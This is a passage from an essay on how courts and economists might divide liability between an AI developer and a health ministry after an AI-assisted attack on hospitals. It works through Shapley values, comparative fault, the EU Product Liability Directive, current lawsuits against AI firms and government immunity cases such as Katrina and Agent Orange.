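Another party's actions can still affect blame by changing the facts about the first party, as when a developer learns that the ministry has put off its repair. Some philosophers go further than Zimmerman would and hold that a party is less responsible for an outcome it helped to cause than for one it caused alone. Even on that view, the ministry's guilt doesn't limit the developer's responsibility, which would be just as limited if the developer's failure had combined with a flood.

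The same point is clearer when either failure alone would have caused the harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two people who carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed it. A court that asks whether the house would have survived without one of the fires would clear both people, which is absurd because each was just as careless regardless of the other's fire.

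Unlike blame, compensation has a fixed total, which is the victims' loss. If the patients lost $100 million, they should receive $100 million, and whatever one party doesn't pay must be paid by the other or borne by the patients. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros, 2020) describes a widespread view that the fairness of making someone pay varies with their responsibility for the harm. On that view, blame can guide how the bill is divided, but a party's share doesn't show how badly it behaved. If an inquiry scored the developer's blame at 9 out of 10 and the ministry's at 6, they would pay 60% and 40%. Scores of 3 and 2 would give the same split.

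People's judgments of responsibility may not add up to 100% either. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* opens with a council election in Walton, Kentucky, that tied at 669 votes each. Ten minutes before the polls closed, one candidate's wife phoned him to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he told her not to bother. Her vote would have broken the tie, but so would the vote of any other supporter who stayed at home. If people judge responsibility by the difference each person made, each of these supporters made the whole difference, so their shares could total more than 100%.

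Jurors who must express fault in percentages may use those percentages to decide who pays. In some places, a defendant becomes liable for the whole loss once its share of the fault passes a threshold such as 51%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes an experiment to test whether mock jurors adjust their percentages to trigger or avoid such rules. The cases involve generative AI and include a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. A juror who adjusted the percentages for this reason would be presenting a decision about who should pay as a finding about blame. The paper also cites earlier research by Hans that did not support the simple theory that jurors hold companies liable because companies are wealthy.

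### Dividing the $100 million

The hospital patients lose $40 million if only the developer fails, $20 million if only the ministry fails and $100 million if both do, and the two precautions cost $5 million and $3 million. Four simple calculations on these figures give different impressions of who matters more:

| Measure | Developer | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided if this party had not failed | $80 million | $60 million |
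| Shapley value | $60 million | $40 million |
| Loss avoided per dollar of precaution | $16 | $20 |
| Total cost if only this party takes its precaution | $25 million | $43 million |

The amounts in the first row come from removing one failure at a time. The safeguard alone would have reduced the loss from $100 million to $20 million, and the repair alone would have reduced it to $40 million. These reductions measure how much loss each party could have prevented, but they can't serve as shares of the bill. They add up to $140 million because the damage that needed both failures is counted in full for each party.

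The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953, solves this by adding the failures one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results. If the developer fails first, its failure adds $40 million and the ministry's then adds $60 million. If the ministry fails first, its failure adds $20 million and the developer's adds $80 million. The developer's average is therefore $60 million and the ministry's is $40 million. For two parties the formula is:

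Share = ½ × (loss if only this party fails) + ½ × (total loss − loss if only the other party fails)

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) defends this method by the properties it guarantees. The shares add up to the loss, parties whose failures have the same effects pay the same, and a party's share never falls unless its own effects shrink. The paper also sets limits on how the loss can be divided. A party should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, and at most the damage its involvement added. The developer should then pay between $40 million and $80 million and the ministry between $20 million and $60 million, and neither can reasonably object to a split within these limits.

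The basic Shapley value ignores fault, so it would give the same result if the ministry had never received a warning. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) instead apportions damage by both causation and degree of misconduct. In the hospital example, each party pays for the damage it would have caused alone, and they divide the remaining $40 million according to how badly each behaved. An equal split gives the ordinary Shapley value. If the ministry deserves three-quarters of the $40 million because it ignored a written warning, each party pays $50 million in total.

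An English court divided a loss in this way without mentioning Shapley. Ferey and Dehez describe the case of Mrs Webb, whose leg had been weak since childhood polio. In 1994 she tripped on the badly maintained forecourt of her employer, Barclays Bank, and a hospital later gave her negligent advice to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and then sought a share from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of the loss to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It made the bank bear all of the first amount and a quarter of the second, because the fall was the reason she was being treated. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006.

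The court could separate the fall from the amputation because one happened after the other. An inquiry into the hospital attack would have to estimate two losses that never happened, and the parties would certainly dispute the estimates. The method doesn't work as well when either failure would have been enough to cause the harm alone. In the two-fires case, each person would have to pay at least the full value of the house, so no division satisfies the limits. The Shapley value still assigns half to each.

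The result also depends on whom the calculation includes. The attackers also caused the loss, since it would not have happened without them. If they count as a third party, their share under the Shapley value is about $43.3 million, the developer's is $33.3 million and the ministry's is $23.3 million. The attackers are unlikely to pay, so their part becomes an orphan share, which is a part of the loss owed by a party that is missing, insolvent or immune. Someone then has to decide whether the developer, the ministry or the patients should absorb it. Including the attackers lowers the calculated shares of the developer and the ministry by more than $16 million each, although neither behaved any better.

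Shares that total 100% may also be too small to make the parties careful. Suppose the developer knows that the ministry has put off its repair, and the chance of an attack is 8%. The $5 million safeguard would prevent an $80 million loss, so it is worth $6.4 million on average. But if the developer expects to pay only $60 million after an attack, it would pay $4.8 million on average without the safeguard, so skipping it saves money.

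Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this conflict. The best incentives can require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the damage they did, and the victim would then receive too much unless the extra went elsewhere. In the hospital example, the developer would pay $80 million and the ministry $60 million, and $40 million of the total would go to someone other than the patients. They warn that people could find this unfair, and suggest choosing whichever split within the acceptable limits gives the best incentives. For the developer in this example, a share of $62.5 million or more would be enough.

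### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who care more about preventing accidents than about fairness often ask who could have prevented the harm at the least cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this idea into a rule for courts. The court decides which party was best placed to weigh the precautions against the risk and act on the result, rather than doing the weighing itself with Learned Hand's formula. That party then bears the loss, whether or not it was careless, so it has an incentive to find the cheapest precaution.

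The cheapest avoider is hard to identify in the hospital example. Each dollar spent on the ministry's repair prevents $20 of loss, compared with $16 for the developer's safeguard. But if only one party acts, the total cost is lower with the developer's safeguard, at $25 million ($5 million for the safeguard and $20 million of damage), than with the ministry's repair, at $43 million. The best outcome, a total of $8 million, requires both to act, so it has no single cheapest avoider.

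These figures assume that the attack is certain. In advance, one has to multiply the damage by its probability, and this changes the answer:

| Chance of attack | Neither acts | Ministry alone | Developer alone | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $7.0 million | $5.8 million | $6.4 million | $8 million |
| 12% | $12.0 million | $7.8 million | $7.4 million | $8 million |
| 20% | $20.0 million | $11.0 million | $9.0 million | $8 million |

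It costs least if the ministry alone acts when the risk is between 5% and 10%, the developer alone acts between 10% and 15%, and both act above that. A small disagreement about the risk can therefore shift the whole cost from one party to the other. The economist Mario Rizzo objected to this kind of test for similar reasons. As *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument, courts in a changing world lack the information to tell which party could have avoided the harm at lower cost, and would do better to make whoever caused it pay.

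The calculations also cover only this hospital network's patients. If the developer's safeguard also protected a second network of the same kind, it would prevent $32 of loss per dollar spent, while the ministry would still prevent $20 because it would have to pay for a second repair. But the repair would also help against attackers who used another company's model or none at all. It is therefore often cheaper for a developer to protect against misuse of its own model, and for a ministry to protect against the many other ways of breaking into a hospital's computers.

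*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus, with caveats, that AI developers are the least cost avoiders, meaning the parties that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. But that comparison is with users and operators, not governments, so it doesn't settle whether a developer or a ministry should have protected the hospitals.

Putting the whole loss on the cheapest avoider is risky when both parties can help prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that frees one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. If the developer alone had to pay for the attack, the ministry would save $3 million by putting off its repair, and the patients would be exposed to a $20 million loss even if the developer did everything right.

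## How do courts divide a loss among parties at fault?

Courts use one set of rules to reduce a careless claimant's damages and another to divide the loss among wrongdoers who together harmed someone else. Either set could apply to a government that failed to prepare for an AI attack, depending on who is suing.

### From a complete bar to a reduced award

For more than a century, English judges awarded nothing to claimants whose own carelessness contributed to their injuries. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man repairing his house had put a pole across part of a road in Derby, and a rider going fast at dusk hit it. The rider lost because someone taking ordinary care would have seen the pole. Under this rule, a small mistake by the victim could free a defendant who had behaved much worse from liability. The rule could also discourage claimants from presenting evidence. In the first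 *Wagon Mound* case, the wharf's owners had a reason not to prove that the fire was foreseeable, because doing so could have shown that they were careless too.

Britain's Law Revision Committee reported in 1939 on the rule that a claimant who was partly at fault could recover nothing, and an attempt at reform failed in 1943, according to the legal scholar Steele. Parliament abolished the rule in the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*. Since then, a claimant who is partly at fault can still win, but the court reduces the damages by the amount it thinks "just and equitable", given the claimant's share of responsibility for the damage.

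The Act refers to responsibility for the damage, not for the accident. English courts therefore award less to car passengers whose injuries were worse because they wore no seat belt, even though they did nothing to cause the crash. A ministry that kept no backups could recover less for the same reason, even if better preparation would not have kept the attackers out.

### How judges choose a percentage

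The Act has no formula for the reduction. Judges weigh how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the damage (its "causative potency") and how blameworthy each party was. The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how far they can disagree about the result.

In January 2004 a school minibus stopped on a main road in north-east Scotland, about 40 minutes after sunset. A 13-year-old girl got off, stepped out from behind the bus and ran into the path of a car doing 50 miles an hour. The driver had seen the bus but had not slowed down, and told the court that the risk of children running out was "not his fault". The trial judge found that he should have been driving at no more than 40, and that at that speed the girl would have got across safely.

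The trial judge nevertheless put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, for "reckless folly". The Scottish appeal court reduced this to 70%. It said that she had been careless rather than reckless, that a child cannot easily judge a car's speed in poor light, and that a car is potentially a dangerous weapon. The UK Supreme Court then reduced her share to 50%, by three votes to two. On the same facts, she would have received £100,000 for every £1 million of loss under the first decision, £300,000 under the second and £500,000 under the third.

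Lord Reed, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that no apportionment can be proved correct. The driver had broken a duty to the girl, while she had neglected her own safety, so the court was "not comparing like with like". He called the exercise "rough and ready" and noted that judges prefer round figures. The comparison should be easier when both wrongdoers failed the same victims, as the developer and the ministry did in the hospital example, but their shares would still be estimates.

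In *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, an employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and not to work under it. They gave up, and one of them went to work underneath and died when it fell. The House of Lords put 80% of the responsibility on him because, although both men were at fault up to then, only he chose to work there. In *Eagle v Chambers*, a driver impaired by alcohol hit a woman walking down the middle of a well-lit road. The Court of Appeal reduced her share of the responsibility from 60% to 40%, partly because a car can do far more damage to a pedestrian than a pedestrian can do to a car. Claimants could make the same argument against a company that releases a model able to break into thousands of networks.

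### American thresholds

Most American states have also abandoned the complete bar, although a few, including Maryland and Virginia, largely keep it. California and New York use pure comparative fault, under which a claimant who is 90% to blame still recovers 10% of the loss. Most other states deny recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds it. A claimant who is exactly 50% to blame recovers nothing in Colorado but half the loss in Texas.

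The table shows what a claimant with a $100 million loss would recover from a single defendant:

| Claimant's share of the fault | Complete bar | Pure comparative fault | Cut off at 50% | Cut off above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| 60% | Nothing | $40 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Supporters of a cut-off think it is wrong for the party most at fault to collect damages. But with a cut-off, a small difference in a claimant's share of the fault can decide whether it recovers anything, and judges admit that these shares are imprecise. Under the Colorado rule, raising a claimant's share from 49% to 50% would cost it $51 million.

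### Whose carelessness counts?

Contributory negligence is a defence based on the claimant's own carelessness. If the hospital patients sue the AI developer, the developer cannot use the ministry's neglect as contributory negligence to reduce their damages, because the patients were not the ones who were careless. The ministry is instead another possible wrongdoer, and the court has to decide how to divide the damages between it and the developer.

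The defence does fit when a government sues for its own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding its computers. It may apply even if nobody could have sued the government over the same neglect. The 1945 Act defines fault to include conduct that would make someone liable to others, or that would have supported the old defence of contributory negligence. For the second kind, the claimant need only have failed to look after its own interests. A ministry that owes its patients no damages for ignoring a warning could therefore still lose part of its own claim against the developer.

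### The hospital loss at 60/40

Suppose a court treats the patients' $100 million loss as a single, indivisible loss and finds the developer 60% at fault and the ministry 40%. The developer would object that the patients would have lost $20 million even with its safeguard in place. If the court agreed, the developer would owe them at most $80 million.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the whole $100 million from either wrongdoer. They would probably choose the developer if it had the money and suing the state was harder. The developer could then claim $40 million from the ministry. A claim like this between wrongdoers is called contribution, and Barclays Bank used one to recover part of Mrs Webb's settlement from the hospital trust. If everyone can pay, the developer bears $60 million, the ministry bears $40 million and the patients are fully compensated.

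Several liability gives the same result if the patients win against both wrongdoers. They collect $60 million from the developer and $40 million from the ministry, and neither has to claim contribution from the other. But the patients have to win both claims to recover in full, and they bear the risk that the developer or the ministry cannot pay.

The two rules give different results if the ministry is immune, as the US government was after Texas City. Under several liability, the patients still get only $60 million and bear the remaining $40 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays them the full $100 million. The developer then usually has no claim against the ministry, because contribution generally requires the other party to be liable to the victim too, as it does under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

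If the ministry instead sues over its own $100 million loss, its 40% share of the fault reduces its award to $60 million. The ministry bears the other $40 million, which ultimately comes from taxpayers.

| Situation | Developer bears | Ministry bears | Patients bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, both can be sued | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| Several liability, both can be sued | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |
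| Joint and several liability, ministry immune | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Several liability, ministry immune | $60 million | Nothing | $40 million |
| Ministry sues for its own $100 million loss | $60 million | $40 million | Not involved |

Joint and several liability protects the patients at the expense of whichever wrongdoer can pay. The rule is easier to defend when a developer that has to pay everything is 60% at fault than when it is 5% at fault. If the developer went bankrupt and the ministry was not immune, the patients could instead collect everything from the ministry, and taxpayers would pay the developer's $60 million on top of the ministry's own share.

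Many American states have therefore limited joint and several liability. In states that apply it only to parties whose share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%, a developer found 60% at fault would owe the whole loss, and one found 50% at fault would owe only half. The patients' chance of full payment would depend on how a jury divided the blame between two other parties, even though the patients had done nothing wrong.

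### Blaming an absent party

A developer can try to shift blame to someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, which American lawyers call the empty-chair defence. This may defeat the claim entirely if the developer can show that the absent party was the only legal cause of the harm. More often, the developer accepts that it may have been at fault and argues that someone else deserves a large share of the blame.

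Under full joint and several liability, the partial version doesn't help the developer against the patients, because the developer owes them full damages whatever the ministry's share. Under several liability, every percentage point the jury assigns to the ministry saves the developer $1 million. If the ministry is immune, it has little reason to defend itself in court. The patients then have to play down the failings of a ministry that may have treated them badly, because they can collect nothing for its share.

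American states differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone outside the case. Those that allow it often require the defendant to name the absent party in advance so that the claimant can sue it, but this does not help the claimant if that party is immune from suit.

Courts can also assign a share of the loss to attackers who are absent from the case. Under several liability, using the Shapley shares that count the attackers as a third party, the patients would recover only the developer's third of their loss if the ministry were immune and the attackers were missing. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers that drafts model rules, recommends instead that a party that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. That seems right, because otherwise the developer would owe less for leaving out a safeguard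 if an attacker did exactly what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

### The revised EU rules

The European Union has largely ruled out the empty-chair defence for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they do not need to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

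Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires member states to ensure that a company's liability is not reduced when "an act or omission of a third party" helped to cause the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security hole in a product. It describes the third party as a person "other than a potentially liable economic operator", meaning someone outside the supply chain. A regulator or a health ministry would ordinarily fit that description.

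A developer with a defective model therefore can't reduce what it owes an injured person by arguing that the regulator should have stopped the release. It may be able to recover money from the state afterwards, but this would depend on national law. Article 13 preserves national rules on contribution, while the directive itself provides for recourse only against other companies liable for the product. If national law protects the state from such a claim, the developer pays the full amount, as in the third row of the table.

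A developer can escape liability by blaming the law only if it proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. The directive's preamble makes clear that the requirement must be precisely the reason for the defect. This defence would apply if a rule forced a developer to remove a safeguard, but not if a regulator merely allowed the release or had no rules. Member states also cannot cap or exclude developers' liability under the directive.

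A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. The preamble's example is a person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. This rule wouldn't affect the hospital patients' compensation, since they aren't responsible for how the ministry maintains its network.

The European Union, however, allowed only individuals to claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Patients injured by a delayed operation could claim, but patients whose only complaint was a leak of their records could not. The hospital network could not claim for its ruined computers. The patients would also have to show that the model was defective. The attacker in the preamble's example exploits a weakness in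 the product itself, but the hospital's attackers used the model as a tool to exploit a weakness in the hospital's network. Courts will have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a model to refuse to help with such an attack.

A public body may be a manufacturer rather than a third party. Anyone who substantially modifies a product, or develops one for their own use, can count as a manufacturer. The European Union stated in the preamble that products made for publicly funded services can have a business character. A ministry that built its own diagnostic tool might therefore be jointly and severally liable with the company that supplied a defective model for it.

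The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules continued only for products marketed before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Models already on sale stay under the old rules, although the preamble suggests that a substantial update could count as a new product.

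Countries also have to put the directive into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. The EU also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have filled some of the directive's gaps. Jahangir (2026) discussed the withdrawal with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. By late October, members of the Parliament were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

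### Claims against AI developers in 2026

The United States has no equivalent law, so claimants mostly rely on rules that judges developed for other kinds of harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that these rules already cover developers, who owe reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk. Breaking a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying the law is usually not enough to disprove negligence. Developers therefore can't rely on weak regulation to protect them unless legislators have made compliance a defence.

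The law is less settled when someone else misuses the AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which the industry's own warnings make hard to argue. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and courts might treat AI developers the same way. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 university shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

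Claimants would prefer strict liability, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Without it, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves.

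A group of cases in San Francisco may decide whether product liability offers another route. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes one claimant, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His suit is one of 33 coordinated before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would keep it outside the stricter rules for products. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. In Europe, the revised directive treats new software as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet. If OpenAI won its argument, the American families would still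 have their negligence claims.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the companies were liable.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The new suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and Iowa's has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Because these states are mainly enforcing consumer and privacy laws rather than claiming for damage to their own computers, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a state's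 failure to regulate AI was contributory negligence. It might argue this if the same state sued over an attack on its hospitals.

AI agents will make fault harder to divide. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) that an agent may split a task among thousands of others, and nobody can then easily reconstruct who or what made each decision. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the result. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine the system's inner workings. This inference helps a victim show that something went wrong, but it doesn't establish how much of the fault belongs to the developer, the company that customised the agent or the public body that deployed it.

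## When must a government answer for failing to regulate or prepare?

A court could find the health ministry 40% at fault for the hospital attack and still have no power to make it pay. Most legal systems protect governments from some claims about how they govern, and the protection tends to be strongest for failures to regulate, warn or prepare.

### Immunity, discretion and the duty to rescue

American law starts from sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent, which the US Supreme Court restated in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows some suits, but its exception for officials' discretionary decisions, which defeated the Texas City victims' claims, applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

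The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out how judges apply the exception in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2012). They first ask whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If it did, the official had no choice and the exception doesn't apply. If the official did have a choice, they ask whether that kind of choice could be based on social, economic or political considerations. The official need not have considered these, because the decision only has to be "susceptible to policy analysis".

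The health ministry would probably pass this test. If no rule set a deadline for the repair, and the $3 million could have paid for nurses instead, an American court would likely call the delay discretionary, even if it actually happened because nobody read the warning.

A government may have to answer in court for a regulatory failure if its officials broke a binding rule. In 1979 an oral vaccine gave two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

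Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, required the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian federal systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). If such a directive set a fixed deadline, an agency that missed it would find it harder to argue that it had discretion than an agency with only a general duty to be careful. Governments therefore have a reason to keep their own duties vague.

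Judges defend the exception mainly on democratic grounds. Voters choose the people who decide whether to spend money on levees or schools, and a damages claim would let a court revisit that decision after a flood. Liability might also discourage governments from helping at all. The Fifth Circuit noted that Congress took on nationwide flood control in 1928 on the condition that the federal government would not be liable for flood damage.

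The democratic argument for immunity is weak when nobody made a decision. An official who loses a warning has not chosen schools over levees, yet the exception covers the lapse if someone could have made such a choice. Cost can also be an argument against immunity, because a government can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers, whereas immunity leaves it with the people whose houses flooded. A better argument for immunity is that damages may not make officials more careful. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, supports a large role for liability in governing AI but expects it to have little effect on officials, who respond more to political than to economic incentives. That weakens the case for suing governments to deter carelessness, but not the case for suing them to compensate victims.

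Even where people can sue the state, they must show that it owed them a duty. In August 2009 Joanna Michael rang the emergency number from her home in Wales and said her former partner had attacked her and was threatening to kill her. A call handler passed on her message without the threat to kill, the police gave it a lower priority, and her former partner killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that her family could not sue the police for negligence. The majority saw no good reason to treat the police differently from anyone else who merely fails to prevent a harm.

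A regulator that tested a model and assured hospitals it was safe might owe them a duty because of that assurance, while one that never looked at the model would probably owe them nothing. Such a rule is hard to defend because it makes the more conscientious regulator more likely to be sued.

### Light cigarettes

Companies facing large claims have often tried to bring the government into court with them. In British Columbia, the province sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, and a group of smokers sued over "light" cigarettes. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *The Elusiveness of a Workable Test*, both suits alleged that the companies had falsely presented low-tar cigarettes as safer. The companies denied this, but argued that if they were liable, Canada's federal government should help pay. They alleged that federal officials had told smokers and manufacturers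 that low-tar cigarettes were less harmful, and had developed tobacco strains for those cigarettes.

Tobacco companies accused the Canadian government of negligent design, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. They also sought a formal declaration about its conduct even if it did not have to pay, according to York University's *R v Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2011). The Supreme Court of Canada struck out every claim before trial, holding that the companies had no reasonable chance of winning even if their allegations were true.

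The court treated the advice about low-tar cigarettes as government policy. It held that the state is not liable for core policy decisions based on social, economic and political factors, unless they are irrational or made in bad faith. The companies' claim for contribution in the province's suit also failed because, even if the federal government had breached a duty to smokers, it would not be directly liable to British Columbia, according to the extracts in Tobacco Control Laws' *R. v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd., et al*.

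If an AI developer tried to hold a ministry liable for encouraging hospitals to use AI as part of a plan for economic growth, Canadian courts would probably treat the encouragement as policy. If one level of government sued the developer to recover that government's own costs, the developer could not make another level pay part of them merely by showing that the other level had failed the public.

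An Imperial Tobacco executive complained in Maclean's (*Ottawa off the hook in tobacco lawsuits*) that the government ought to answer for its actions. The company wanted to save money, but the complaint had some merit. Because the court struck out the claims against the government, no judge heard evidence on whether the officials' advice had been careless. The ruling established that the government did not have to pay, but left open how much blame it deserved.

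McCarthy Tétrault objected that the decision made it harder than ever to tell policy from other government conduct. The Supreme Court of Canada tried to clarify the distinction in *Nelson (City) v. Marchi* (2021). A city had cleared snow from its parking spaces and left a snowbank along the kerb, and a woman seriously injured her leg trying to cross it. The court held that the way the workers cleared the snow was not core policy, since nobody senior had weighed public priorities in deciding to leave the snowbank. Under this approach, a Canadian ministry that approved and paid for the hospital repair but then forgot to carry it out would have a weak claim to immunity, though the claim would be stronger if the minister had cut the repair from the budget.

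### Agent Orange

The American manufacturers of Agent Orange had a more sympathetic case than the tobacco companies, because the government had required at least one of them to produce it. In the 1960s the US military wanted a herbicide to strip the forests of Vietnam. It prescribed the formula and told suppliers to identify the contents only by a three-inch orange band on the drums. Veterans later sued the manufacturers, saying dioxin in the herbicide had made them ill. The companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial.

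Two of the companies, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to reimburse them. Hercules had paid $18.8 million of the settlement and Thompson $3.1 million, and together they had spent more than $9 million on legal costs. Their claims for contribution under the law of negligence had already failed, so they argued that the government had promised through its contracts to protect them. They said that by supplying the specifications, the government had guaranteed that following them would not expose the companies to claims. Thompson added that the government had forced it to produce the herbicide and knew more about the hazards, and so must have agreed to cover its losses.

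The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two. It held that a customer who supplies specifications guarantees only that the contractor can do the job by following them, not that nobody will sue later. It also did not believe that an official had implicitly promised unlimited cover, since federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. Statutes allowed the government to promise such cover to some contractors, but under detailed conditions that would be pointless if the promise could be implied.

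Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies should have a chance to prove their allegations. They said the government knew the herbicide was unsafe and didn't tell them, stopped them from adding labels that might have promoted safe use, and let soldiers use the empty containers for showers and barbecues. A company that knew all this would have charged more or bought insurance, so Breyer found it plausible that both sides had expected the government to bear the risk. If the allegations were true, this is the fairer reading, because otherwise the government pays nothing even though it had the knowledge and the control.

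The companies appealed to "simple fairness". The majority replied that the veterans could not recover from the government either, which is true but only makes the result worse. American law also gives contractors a defence if they followed the government's specifications and warned it of any hazard that they knew about and it did not. The appeals court relied solely on this defence when it ruled against nearly 300 claimants who had stayed out of the settlement and sued the manufacturers. These claimants could not recover from the companies because the government had made the decisions, and the government was immune.

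A developer that builds a model to military specifications faces the same law. It should get any promise of indemnity in writing, from an official with authority to give it, because a court is unlikely to infer one from the pressure the developer was under.

### The New Orleans levees

The victims of Hurricane Katrina came closer to winning. The Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds many of America's waterways and flood defences, had dug a shipping channel between New Orleans and the Gulf of Mexico. It designed the channel to be 500 to 600 feet wide and left the banks unprotected against waves. Ships' wakes eroded the banks until the channel averaged 1,970 feet wide. In 2005 the wider channel helped the hurricane drive a surge through a levee and flood St Bernard Parish and part of the city.

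The Corps had plenty of notice. In reports in 1984 and 1988, it recognised that the north bank was close to giving way, which would expose people living behind it to hurricanes. It considered protecting the bank but preferred to keep dredging, and it wanted local people to share the cost of protection. In the mid-1990s it found that the protection would cost less than it had estimated.

More than 400 people sued over damage from the hurricane. Seven of them went to trial against the government over the channel, and the judge found the government fully liable to three. The government claimed two kinds of immunity. The first, under the flood-control statute of 1928, did not cover the channel because the Corps had built it for ships rather than flood control. It did cover the levees along the city's drainage canals, which were part of a flood-control scheme.

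The second was the discretionary function exception, which defeated every claim. The claimants argued that the Corps had made a scientific mistake about erosion, not a policy choice. The appeals court agreed that the exception does not protect a purely technical decision, but held that the delay could have involved policy, whatever the actual reasons for it. The trial judge had also found that the Corps broke a law requiring it to report on environmental effects. The appeals court held that this was at most an abuse of discretion, which the exception covers.

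The same three Fifth Circuit judges had upheld the victims' wins in March 2012, but they withdrew that opinion in September. Verchick (2012), in *Fifth Circuit's Reversal on Katrina Litigation Leaves Flood Victims Gasping for Air*, called the change a "breathless hairpin turn" and noted that the case could have cost the government billions of dollars. If the same judges can reach opposite answers on the same facts within seven months, the line between technical and policy decisions is not firm. Dyess, in a law journal article, objects that the court denied liability even though the Corps had admitted wrongdoing.

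A government that misjudged a dangerous AI model would probably rely on the same exception. Misreading a test score is a technical mistake, but deciding how to respond usually involves weighing safety against growth, cost or military advantage. Victims would have to show that the misreading alone caused their loss.

### The duty to protect life

Joanna Michael's family lost their negligence claim, but the same judges let their human rights claim about the same call proceed to trial. The European Convention on Human Rights places positive obligations on states, meaning duties to protect people, including from private parties, and a government can breach these duties by doing nothing.

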